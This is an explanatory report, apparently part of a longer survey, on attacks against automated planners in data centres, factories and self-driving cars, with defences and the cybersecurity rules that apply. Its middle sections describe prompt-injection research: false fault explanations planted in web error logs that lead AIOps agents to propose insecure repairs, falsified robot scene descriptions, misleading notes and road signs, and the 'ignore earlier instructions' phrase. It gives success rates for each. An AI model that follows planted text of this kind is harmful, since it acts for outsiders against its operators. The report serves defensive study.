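Breakers and automatic temperature limits do not depend on the planner. They protect equipment by switching it off, which can prevent permanent damage but still causes an outage, and an outage may be all the attacker wants. Power caps that take effect earlier do less harm, since slowing every server for five minutes is usually better than shutting them all down.

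A temperature limit helps against false readings only if it has its own sensor. Modern servers measure the temperature of the air entering them and can shut themselves down if it gets too high. An intruder who hides a hot aisle from the building's controller would therefore also have to falsify the readings of the servers in it to stop them from switching off one after another. Operators can catch the problem sooner by comparing the servers' readings with the temperatures the building's controller reports.

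Quotas limit how much heat or power one customer can add, but a customer with hidden batteries or many false accounts can exceed them. An operator can also limit the total load on each rack or power line, which would stop a local overload even if the operator never discovered that one person held all the accounts.

If forecasts are false or a learned controller is faulty, the operator can fall back on fixed rules that use local temperatures and ignore weather and prices. Cooling then costs more, and an attacker could trigger the fallback repeatedly to waste money, but the servers can keep running. If an intruder is on the building's network, the fallback rules may depend on readings the intruder has falsified, so staff also need a way to run the fans and chillers by hand.

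## Misleading text given to language-model planners

A false temperature reading or stock count enters a conventional planner through a field with a fixed meaning. A planner built on a language model also takes written text as input, and some of that text may come from outsiders.

A language-model planner typically receives its instructions, a description of the situation and a list of possible actions as text. It writes a plan, which other software carries out. Suppose a warehouse robot has to put a crate on shelf 4, and someone has taped a notice to the shelf saying it is out of use. If the robot's camera picks up the notice, its text goes into the same input as the order. Developers can train the model to give the order priority, but training does not guarantee that it always will.

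A language-model planner may process an outsider's text as a genuine instruction or as evidence about the world. A false instruction changes the robot's goal, while false evidence changes the information it uses to plan. For example, a false notice on a shelf can make the planner rule out an action, much as a barrier across a bridge would make it rule out a route.

Planting text to steer a language model is called prompt injection. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), which studies teams of robots, describes two routes. An attacker can alter the task, for example through a compromised task queue, or leave text where the robot will read it. The first requires a network intruder or an insider, but a bystander may be able to do the second. The experiments added the text directly to the robots' observations without using a camera, so the paper calls its success rates an upper bound.

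### Where these planners are in use

Language models already influence driving decisions in commercial vehicles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a model that takes both images and text and gives the driving software "hints" about unusual scenes. The model is too slow to control the car in real time. In an example from Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, and the model prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

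Chinese carmakers use vision-language-action models, which turn images and language into driving actions. XPeng began the full rollout of its second-generation system on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). Li Auto started a similar update for nearly one million users on 10 September, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). It is unclear how much the words on a roadside sign can influence these cars.

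In data centres, language-model agents investigate faults and plan repairs, which they may recommend to an engineer or carry out alone. Conventional schedulers still decide where jobs run. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, cites tools from Dell, Dynatrace, Elastic and others. For factories, the closest tests involve laboratory robots, and it is unclear how many plants use language-model planners in production.

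### Harmful repairs planted in error logs

Pasquini and colleagues studied an attacker with only a bystander's access, who can visit a public website but has no account or stolen password and knows nothing about the system behind the site.

Websites record failed requests to help engineers find faults. These records often include something the visitor sent, such as the address of a page that does not exist, so a visitor can get text into this telemetry without breaking in. In the attack, the attacker used this text to give a false explanation for the errors and suggest a harmful repair that fitted it. The failed requests also set off an alert that started the agent, which searched the telemetry for a cause and found the attacker's explanation.

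The researchers tested three applications from a standard set of simulated IT systems: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. They combined these with two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs, and ran each combination five times, for 180 trials. On average, the agents chose the attacker's repair 90% of the time.

| Harmful repair | Success rate |
|---|---|
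| Add a software source that the attacker controls | 88% |
| Return to an older version with known security flaws | 93% |
| Weaken a security setting | 88% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent submitted the attacker's repair, even if nobody carried it out. Another language model judged whether the submitted repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

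The attack's success rate was lowest for the hotel service, at 82%. That service's telemetry recorded only the web addresses that visitors requested, and encoding those addresses garbled the attacker's text. (The paper also lists 13 failures for this service, which would make the rate 78%.) GPT-4.1 chose the harmful repair in 84% of trials, and the older GPT-4o did so in 96%. These rates may not apply to current agents, because models have improved a great deal since Pasquini and colleagues released the first version of the study in August 2025.

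The attack depended on the false explanations passing for evidence. When the researchers used ten standard prompt injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, none succeeded, and the agent recognised more than half of the attempts as malicious. Of the commercial and academic detectors tested, two missed all the false explanations and a third caught only 15%, probably because a suggested repair looks normal in a discussion of a fault.

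### Removing visitors' words from the telemetry

As a defence, Pasquini and colleagues propose cleaning the telemetry before the agent reads it. During setup, their software sends a unique marker through every input it can find on the website, then searches the telemetry for the marker. This shows which parts of each record a visitor can control. When the system is running, the software replaces those parts with neutral labels such as "user 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can trace fifty errors to one visitor. Engineers can still read the original records.

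With this defence in place, none of the attacks worked. To check whether the cleaning made the agent less useful, the researchers gave it 12 ordinary fault-finding tasks three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and in 17 with it.

Both results have limits. The defence searched for vulnerable inputs with the same software that the attack used, so the test provides little evidence about inputs that this software misses. The researchers recommend that operators add any other vulnerable inputs they know of. The 12 tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port. With other faults, cleaning the records might hide the cause from the agent, for example if an unusual character in a customer's name were crashing the website. The defence also does not protect against false text from other sources, such as a compromised diagnostic tool.

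### False descriptions of a robot's surroundings

*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much more privileged attacker. Many robots convert sensor data into a written description of nearby objects, their positions and what the robot can do with them. The attacker can change a few relevant entries just before this description reaches the planner. The user's instruction, the model and the robot's control software stay the same. The study does not specify how the attacker gets this access, but usually only a network intruder or an insider could alter the entries directly.

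The researchers tested household, block-moving and indoor object-handling tasks in three simulated environments. In one example, a robot told to pick up bread picked up a tomato instead. The table gives averages across the three environments.

| Planning model | Plan adopted the attacker's goal | Robot achieved the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79% | 46% |
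| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97% | 48% |

Many of the altered plans failed because the robot could not reach an object or perform a necessary step. These failures give only partial protection, since a robot that fails at the attacker's task may also fail at its assigned task. That outcome would suit an attacker who wants to stop work, but the last column does not count it as a success.

The percentages cover only tasks that the robot completed without an attack. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the block-moving robot completed 25% of its tasks, so the attack rate for that environment excludes the other 75%. The researchers had also removed attack goals that were impossible in the simulated environment.

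False evidence again changed more plans than commands did. With GPT-5.6-luna in the indoor environment, commands inserted into the description changed about 7% of plans, while false entries changed 48%. False entries had less effect when they were less plausible. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same environment, the share of altered plans fell from 100% to 12.5% when the false information did not suit the type of entry that held it, and to 37.5% when the false entries were inconsistent with one another.

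Liu and colleagues also told a real humanoid robot to follow a route and return to its starting point. When they gave its planner a false description, the robot left the route partway and walked towards a computer. They typed the description by hand because the robot did not send camera images to its planner. The demonstration shows that false text can change a robot's movements, but not that an outsider could get the text into the planner.

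The telemetry study gives stronger evidence about access because its attacker started at a public web page and had to get the text to the agent. Liu and colleagues' results cover only what happens after that step, so their 99% is not comparable with the telemetry study's 90%.

### Notes beside a sorting robot

A bystander might get text to a robot by putting a note in front of its camera. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested this with a task that resembles factory sorting. They photographed a robot's workspace containing plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. A vision-language model had to choose an item and a basket, but the robot never moved.

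The researchers tried 20 misleading notes with three layouts and three wordings of the task. They ran 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note for comparison. The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused the errors the attacker wanted.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels had no effect, but notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system often worked. A false notice that the correct basket was out of use succeeded in 89% of trials with GPT-4o and 82% with Gemini, but only 3% with Qwen. Stating the sorting rule in full made attacks more successful, because some notes could then replace the rule with a false one.

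Nearly every successful attack left a trace in the model's written explanation, which mentioned the note. The success rate therefore has two parts:

success rate ≈ share of trials that mention the note × share of those that follow it

The product is 35.1% × 76.7% ≈ 27% for GPT-4o and 24.2% × 20.7% ≈ 5% for Qwen. Qwen's explanations mentioned the notes less often, and its plans usually ignored the notes that those explanations did mention.

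### Road signs and billboards

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to mislead vision-language models that drive. Their software searched for effective wording and colours by testing many versions on the target model. On recorded street scenes not used in this search, GPT-4o selected the attacker's chosen action 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one. The smaller model InternVL selected it 51% of the time with a sign and 33% without one, so many of the attack's apparent successes on InternVL were ordinary errors.

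The researchers then printed signs and tested them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. With a sign in view, GPT-4o chose to go forward in 88% to 93% of cases, compared with 4% without one. InternVL did so in 42% to 54% of cases, compared with 17% without one. In one case, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision in its explanation but took the sign to mean that going forward was safe.

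Anyone can hold up a sign with misleading text, but this attack also requires querying the model beforehand and knowing the instructions its operator has given it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in real-world tests, but these fell as the camera moved further away, and the distance test covered only one to five metres. A car at 50 km/h travels five metres in about 0.36 seconds, so an attacker would need much larger lettering to influence it in time.

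None of these tests used a production vehicle. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) did test production cars, and altered signs made them display the wrong road sign in 97% of runs. But the attack targeted conventional sign recognition, not a vision-language planner, and a wrong sign on the dashboard does not show that the car would drive differently.

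### Keeping outsiders' text away from the planner

The simplest defence is to remove text that the planner does not need. Samarakoon and colleagues compared this with two other defences in the sorting task. The table shows how often the misleading notes still worked.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore writing in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
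| Ask the same model to check the plan separately | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all writing before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering up text is a workable defence for a robot that sorts by shape and colour, but not for one that has to read shelf numbers or medicine labels. Cars also have to read signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model turned right because of a misleading billboard, but in another scene it drove on despite a genuine "Road Closed" sign. If the model ignored all signs, it would avoid the first error but make the second more often.

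A factory can solve part of this problem by accepting instructions only from authenticated staff and systems. Burbano and colleagues point out that this is impractical on public streets, where a car may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered.

Structured inputs help by separating instructions from observations and restricting what each field can contain. For example, a field for a shelf's status might accept only "open" or "closed", which leaves no room for a command. But the field would still accept a false "closed". Liu and colleagues' attack kept to the expected format, so checking the format alone would not have stopped it. The system also needs to check where each entry came from and whether another source confirms it.

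### Limiting what a misled planner can do

Narrow permissions limit the damage when false text gets through. An agent that can restart a program but not add software sources could not make the first harmful repair in the telemetry study. Returning to an older version is often a legitimate repair, so the operator could restrict it to versions without known security flaws instead of banning it. Pasquini and colleagues warn that most policy-based defences are hard to apply to open-ended work such as fault-finding, where nobody knows in advance which action will be necessary. They did not measure how many attacks narrow permissions would stop or how many genuine repairs such limits would prevent. An attacker might also do harm with permitted actions, for instance by prompting the agent to restart a busy website repeatedly.

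A company can require a person to approve any repair that installs software or changes security settings, but the agent may make the attacker's proposal more convincing. Pasquini and colleagues saw agents add true details to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer who recognises the version number may trust the rest. The study did not test whether engineers would approve these repairs. Approval would be more useful if the engineer could see which records support the diagnosis and which words in them came from a visitor.

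Independent checks work best when they use different information from the planner. In the sorting test, the second check used the same model and photograph as the planner, including the misleading note, which may explain why some bad plans still passed. Waymo's separate safety system checks every path its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Such a check could stop a car heading towards a pedestrian because of a false sign, but a legal, collision-free detour caused by a false road-closure sign would still meet its criteria.

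The car would need other evidence that the road was open, such as recent trips by other cars in the fleet, to recognise that the detour was needless. That evidence could be out of date if a crew had closed the road a minute earlier. It is usually safer for a single car to take the detour while the company confirms the closure before rerouting the rest of the fleet.

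## Planner design and legal duties that limit the damage

Some defences work against any route of attack because they limit the damage a wrong plan can do and don't depend on recognising the attack. They also help against accidents. Cybersecurity laws and standards require a few of these defences, but were written mainly with intruders in mind.

### Planning for the worst plausible input

An ordinary planner picks the plan that costs least if its inputs are correct. A robust planner considers a set U of inputs that might turn out to be true, and picks the plan whose worst cost over that set is lowest:

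robust plan = the plan p with the smallest value of [max over u in U of C(p, u)]

C(p, u) is the cost of carrying out plan p when the true situation is u. In the simplest case, U contains only two situations, normal and disturbed.

| Plan | Normal cost | Cost under disturbance | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 13 | 16 | 16 |

The robust choice is B. It costs 3 more than A in normal operation and 14 less under disturbance. An operator who knows the probability q of a disturbance can compare average costs instead:

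A: 10 + 20q

B: 13 + 3q

B is cheaper on average when 17q is greater than 3, which means the probability of a disturbance is above 3/17, or about 18%. If disturbances happen only 1% of the time, A costs 10.2 on average and B costs 13.03, so an operator who chooses B pays about 28% more for protection it rarely needs.

This comparison suits bad weather and breakdowns better than attacks, because an attacker can react to the choice of plan. A disturbance adds 20 to the cost of plan A but only 3 to the cost of plan B. Someone who thinks an attack is worthwhile only if it adds at least 5 would attack A but not B, so the operator's cost would be 30 with A and 13 with B.

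Robust planning protects only against situations in U, the set the planner considers. If an attacker finds another disturbance that raises the cost of plan A to 18 and of plan B to 40, a planner that left it out of U will still choose B and may incur that cost of 40. Including it changes the robust choice to A, whose worst cost is still 30. But a planner that includes every conceivable disturbance may find that every plan fails under at least one of them, which gives it no basis for choosing.

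Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise in the early 2000s, in which the planner assumes that any input may be wrong, but only a limited number at once. For example, suppose a route has ten roads that normally take two minutes each, and any of them could take three minutes longer. The worst case is 50 minutes if all ten can be slow at the same time, but 26 minutes if at most two can. On a map with n roads, a planner can find the best route under such a limit with at most n + 1 ordinary route searches. The limit is difficult to choose, since an attacker with a hundred false accounts may be able to affect more roads than the operator expected.

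### Spare plans and limits on single reports

An operator can also keep a spare plan that shares few actions with the first, as with the van's separate routes. The planner can find one by adding a penalty to every action in its first plan and searching again, so that it reuses an action only if the alternatives are much worse.

Two plans with no actions in common may still depend on the same database or power supply. If each plan fails 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail only 1% of the time. If about half of those failures come from a shared database that is down 5% of the time, both fail about 5.3% of the time. Spare plans also require paying for an idle machine or a second supplier.

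A planner can also limit how far one report changes a plan by using the median of the reports instead of the average. If nine phones report a travel time of 10 minutes and another falsely reports 100, the average rises to 19 minutes but the median stays at 10. To move the median far, an attacker needs about as many false reports as there are honest ones, which may be easy on a quiet road or where accounts are free.

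The planner can also limit how quickly its estimates change. If an estimated travel time can rise by at most 20% every five minutes, it takes four updates, or 20 minutes, to double. An attacker has to keep sending false reports for that long, but the planner also takes 20 minutes to respond fully to a genuine crash. A sensible operator would therefore apply these limits to decisions that only affect cost, and let a single credible report of danger slow nearby vehicles immediately.

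### Safety limits that an attacker can trigger

An independent safety limit is a rule that a separate component enforces, preferably using its own sensors. It can block a dangerous plan, as Waymo's separate check on proposed paths can, but not one that is only wasteful.

The limit may also give an attacker a way to stop the system. A safety watchdog is a program that brings a vehicle to a controlled stop when it detects an anomaly. Ma points out that anyone who can cause the anomaly can therefore stop the vehicle. The watchdog works as its designers intended, so there may be no bug to fix.

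A car with three independent obstacle sensors illustrates the trade-off. The table shows how many sensors an attacker would have to fool.

| The car stops when | To cause a needless stop | To hide a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports an obstacle | 1 | 3 |
| At least two do | 2 | 2 |
| All three do | 3 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to four, so a more cautious rule makes it harder for an attacker to crash the car but easier to stop it. Only more sensors can make both harder, but they don't help against a real box at the roadside.

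Robust planning can cause the same problem. Suppose a car needs six seconds to turn left, and an oncoming car is 100 m away, travelling at 50 km/h. The oncoming car will arrive in 7.2 seconds, so there is time to turn. But a planner that allows for a speed of 70 km/h calculates that the oncoming car could arrive in 5.1 seconds, so it waits. In steady traffic it may wait indefinitely, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. An attacker could make this worse just by driving past repeatedly. Developers can reduce the harm by giving the car milder options than a full stop, such as slowing down or choosing another route.

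### Gradual rollout and manual fallback

Operators can introduce software updates, new map data and new planning rules gradually. If a company with 4,000 cars starts with 1% of them, a change that makes cars stop will affect 40 cars instead of the whole fleet.

A small trial can easily miss rare faults. If a fault shows up once in 1,000 car-days on average, a trial on 40 cars has only a 4% chance of revealing it in one day and a 63% chance in 25 days. An attacker who tampers with an update could also make it behave normally until every car has it. If the update repairs a security flaw, a longer trial leaves the other 3,960 cars vulnerable for longer.

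A manual fallback has to handle many failures at once. If 400 cars stop and 20 crews can each move two cars an hour, clearing the streets takes ten hours. The operator can test whether its staff would cope by switching off the planner for a scheduled period, with safety measures in place, and measuring how much work still gets done. The drill should also cut off the planner's databases, because an attack could make them unusable too.

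The time people have to take over varies greatly. A factory may be able to follow its last good schedule for several hours, but a moving car's last path is useful for only a few seconds, so the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself before people can take over.

### What vehicle makers have to do

The main international law on vehicle cybersecurity is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). It binds vehicle makers in countries that apply it, including EU members, Britain and Japan. It does not govern the large robotaxi fleets in the United States, which does not apply it, or in China, which has its own mandatory standard.

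A vehicle maker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and separate approval for each vehicle type. To get that approval, it has to assess the risks from every threat on a standard list, along with "any other relevant risk", and protect the vehicle against those it identifies. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle. The maker must then monitor for attacks and report at least once a year, and the authority can withdraw approval if the maker fails to comply.

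The list includes many attacks on planners, such as false satellite signals, false messages between vehicles, one attacker posing as many vehicles, malicious updates, dishonest staff, and attacks that stop the servers vehicles rely on. The listed protection against false messages is for the vehicle to verify their "authenticity and integrity", but a correctly signed message can pass this check and still be false.

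The regulation is still changing. The latest supplement took effect in January 2025. In September 2026 a UN working party approved another, which clarifies the regulation's scope and goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The working party also approved guidance for vehicles that a company modifies after their original approval. A July draft would require a new approval unless the maker has clear evidence that the old one remains valid. This could affect robotaxis built by adding sensors and computers to an existing model.

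ISO/SAE 21434, the standard that includes the attack-feasibility scores, covers only the electrical and electronic systems of mass-produced road vehicles, and its foreword calls its use "entirely voluntary" (ISO, 2021). Makers still have a strong reason to follow it, because the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to it, as the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

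Work on a second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 was due to start in 2026 and take at least three years. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, writes that the new edition will refer to other standards for external systems instead of covering them. A robotaxi's dispatch servers would presumably count as external. Regulation 155 requires makers to consider how a vehicle interacts with such systems, so following the standard alone may not be enough to comply.

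Compliance also does not prove that a car is secure. According to Ma, security teams often have to work from design documents without seeing the code. They can then meet every process requirement in ISO/SAE 21434 and still overlook an open connection to the planner.

### Rules for factories and data centres

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, is voluntary unless a contract or a national rule requires it. A plant that follows it divides its systems into zones, controls the connections between them, and chooses a security level for each zone. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The requirements for control systems include checking inputs and putting outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. Input checks can still miss a plausible false record, such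 as the 3.5-hour cutting time.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) legally binds makers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU, including factory scheduling software. Its requirements include protection against unauthorised access and resilience against denial of service. Article 2 of the *CRA regulation* (2024) exempts products covered by the EU's main vehicle-safety law, so most cars fall under Regulation 155 instead.

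Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but makers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The first report is due within 24 hours of the maker finding out. Of two law firms that describe the reporting duty, Jones Day (2026) notes that it covers products already on the market, and Addleshaw Goddard adds that it continues after the maker stops supporting a product. If attackers exploited a new flaw in DELMIA Apriso today, its French maker would have to tell the authorities, but the act would not force a factory to install the repair.

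The NIS2 Directive places duties on organisations that use such systems. It covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud and data-centre providers and makers of cars, machinery and chemicals. These companies must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, prepare backups and recovery plans, and report significant incidents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more detailed requirements for cloud and data-centre providers. It is less clear whether the directive covers robotaxi companies, because its road-transport entries refer to traffic authorities and operators of "intelligent transport systems".

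An EU directive takes effect through national laws, which for NIS2 were due by October 2024. In the summer of 2026, the European Commission took Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands to the EU's top court over incomplete laws (Kitson, 2026, *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay*). A company's exact duties therefore still depend on where it operates.

The directive may also change. The Commission proposed simplifying it in January 2026, and the European Parliament was still preparing its first position in June, according to the legislation tracker BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*. A separate proposal would streamline incident reporting. National governments agreed their position on that proposal on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but must still negotiate with Parliament.

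### Do the rules cover customers and bystanders?

None of these rules deals only with break-ins, but their coverage of people who use ordinary access is uneven.

| Rule | Legal status | Who has to act | Attacks without a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Law in countries that apply it | Vehicle makers | Lists false radio signals, but not roadside objects or false bookings |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Vehicle makers and suppliers | Covers attacks on the vehicle's electronics, but not fleet dispatch |
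| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a contract or rule requires it | Plant operators, system installers and equipment makers | Covers overload and invalid inputs, but not a customer's plausible false order |
| Cyber Resilience Act | EU law, with most duties from December 2027 | Makers of connected products, with exceptions including most cars | Covers denial of service against the product |
| NIS2 | EU law, through national laws | Companies in listed sectors | Covers events that make a service unavailable, whoever causes them |

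NIS2 has the broadest wording. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services (European Union, 2022). The definition does not mention unauthorised access, so it can include a flood of ordinary web visits that makes a site unavailable. An attack that only triggers the autoscaler and raises the owner's bill may not count, because the service keeps working and nobody alters or steals any data.

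Regulation 155 is harder to apply to a bystander. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a cardboard box beside the road does not interfere with any component. An approval authority could argue that a needless stop is another "relevant risk" when someone causes it deliberately, but a maker could reply that the stop is a driving fault and belongs under safety rules. False bookings fit the definition even less well, since the fifty cars in San Francisco worked normally and the servers that sent them apparently did too.

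Safety regulators can act without deciding whether an event was a cyberattack. California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways because its cars had entered closed lanes, and China paused new licences after the Wuhan failure. Permit conditions could also require a company to limit how many cars it sends to one street or to show how quickly it can clear a blocked road.
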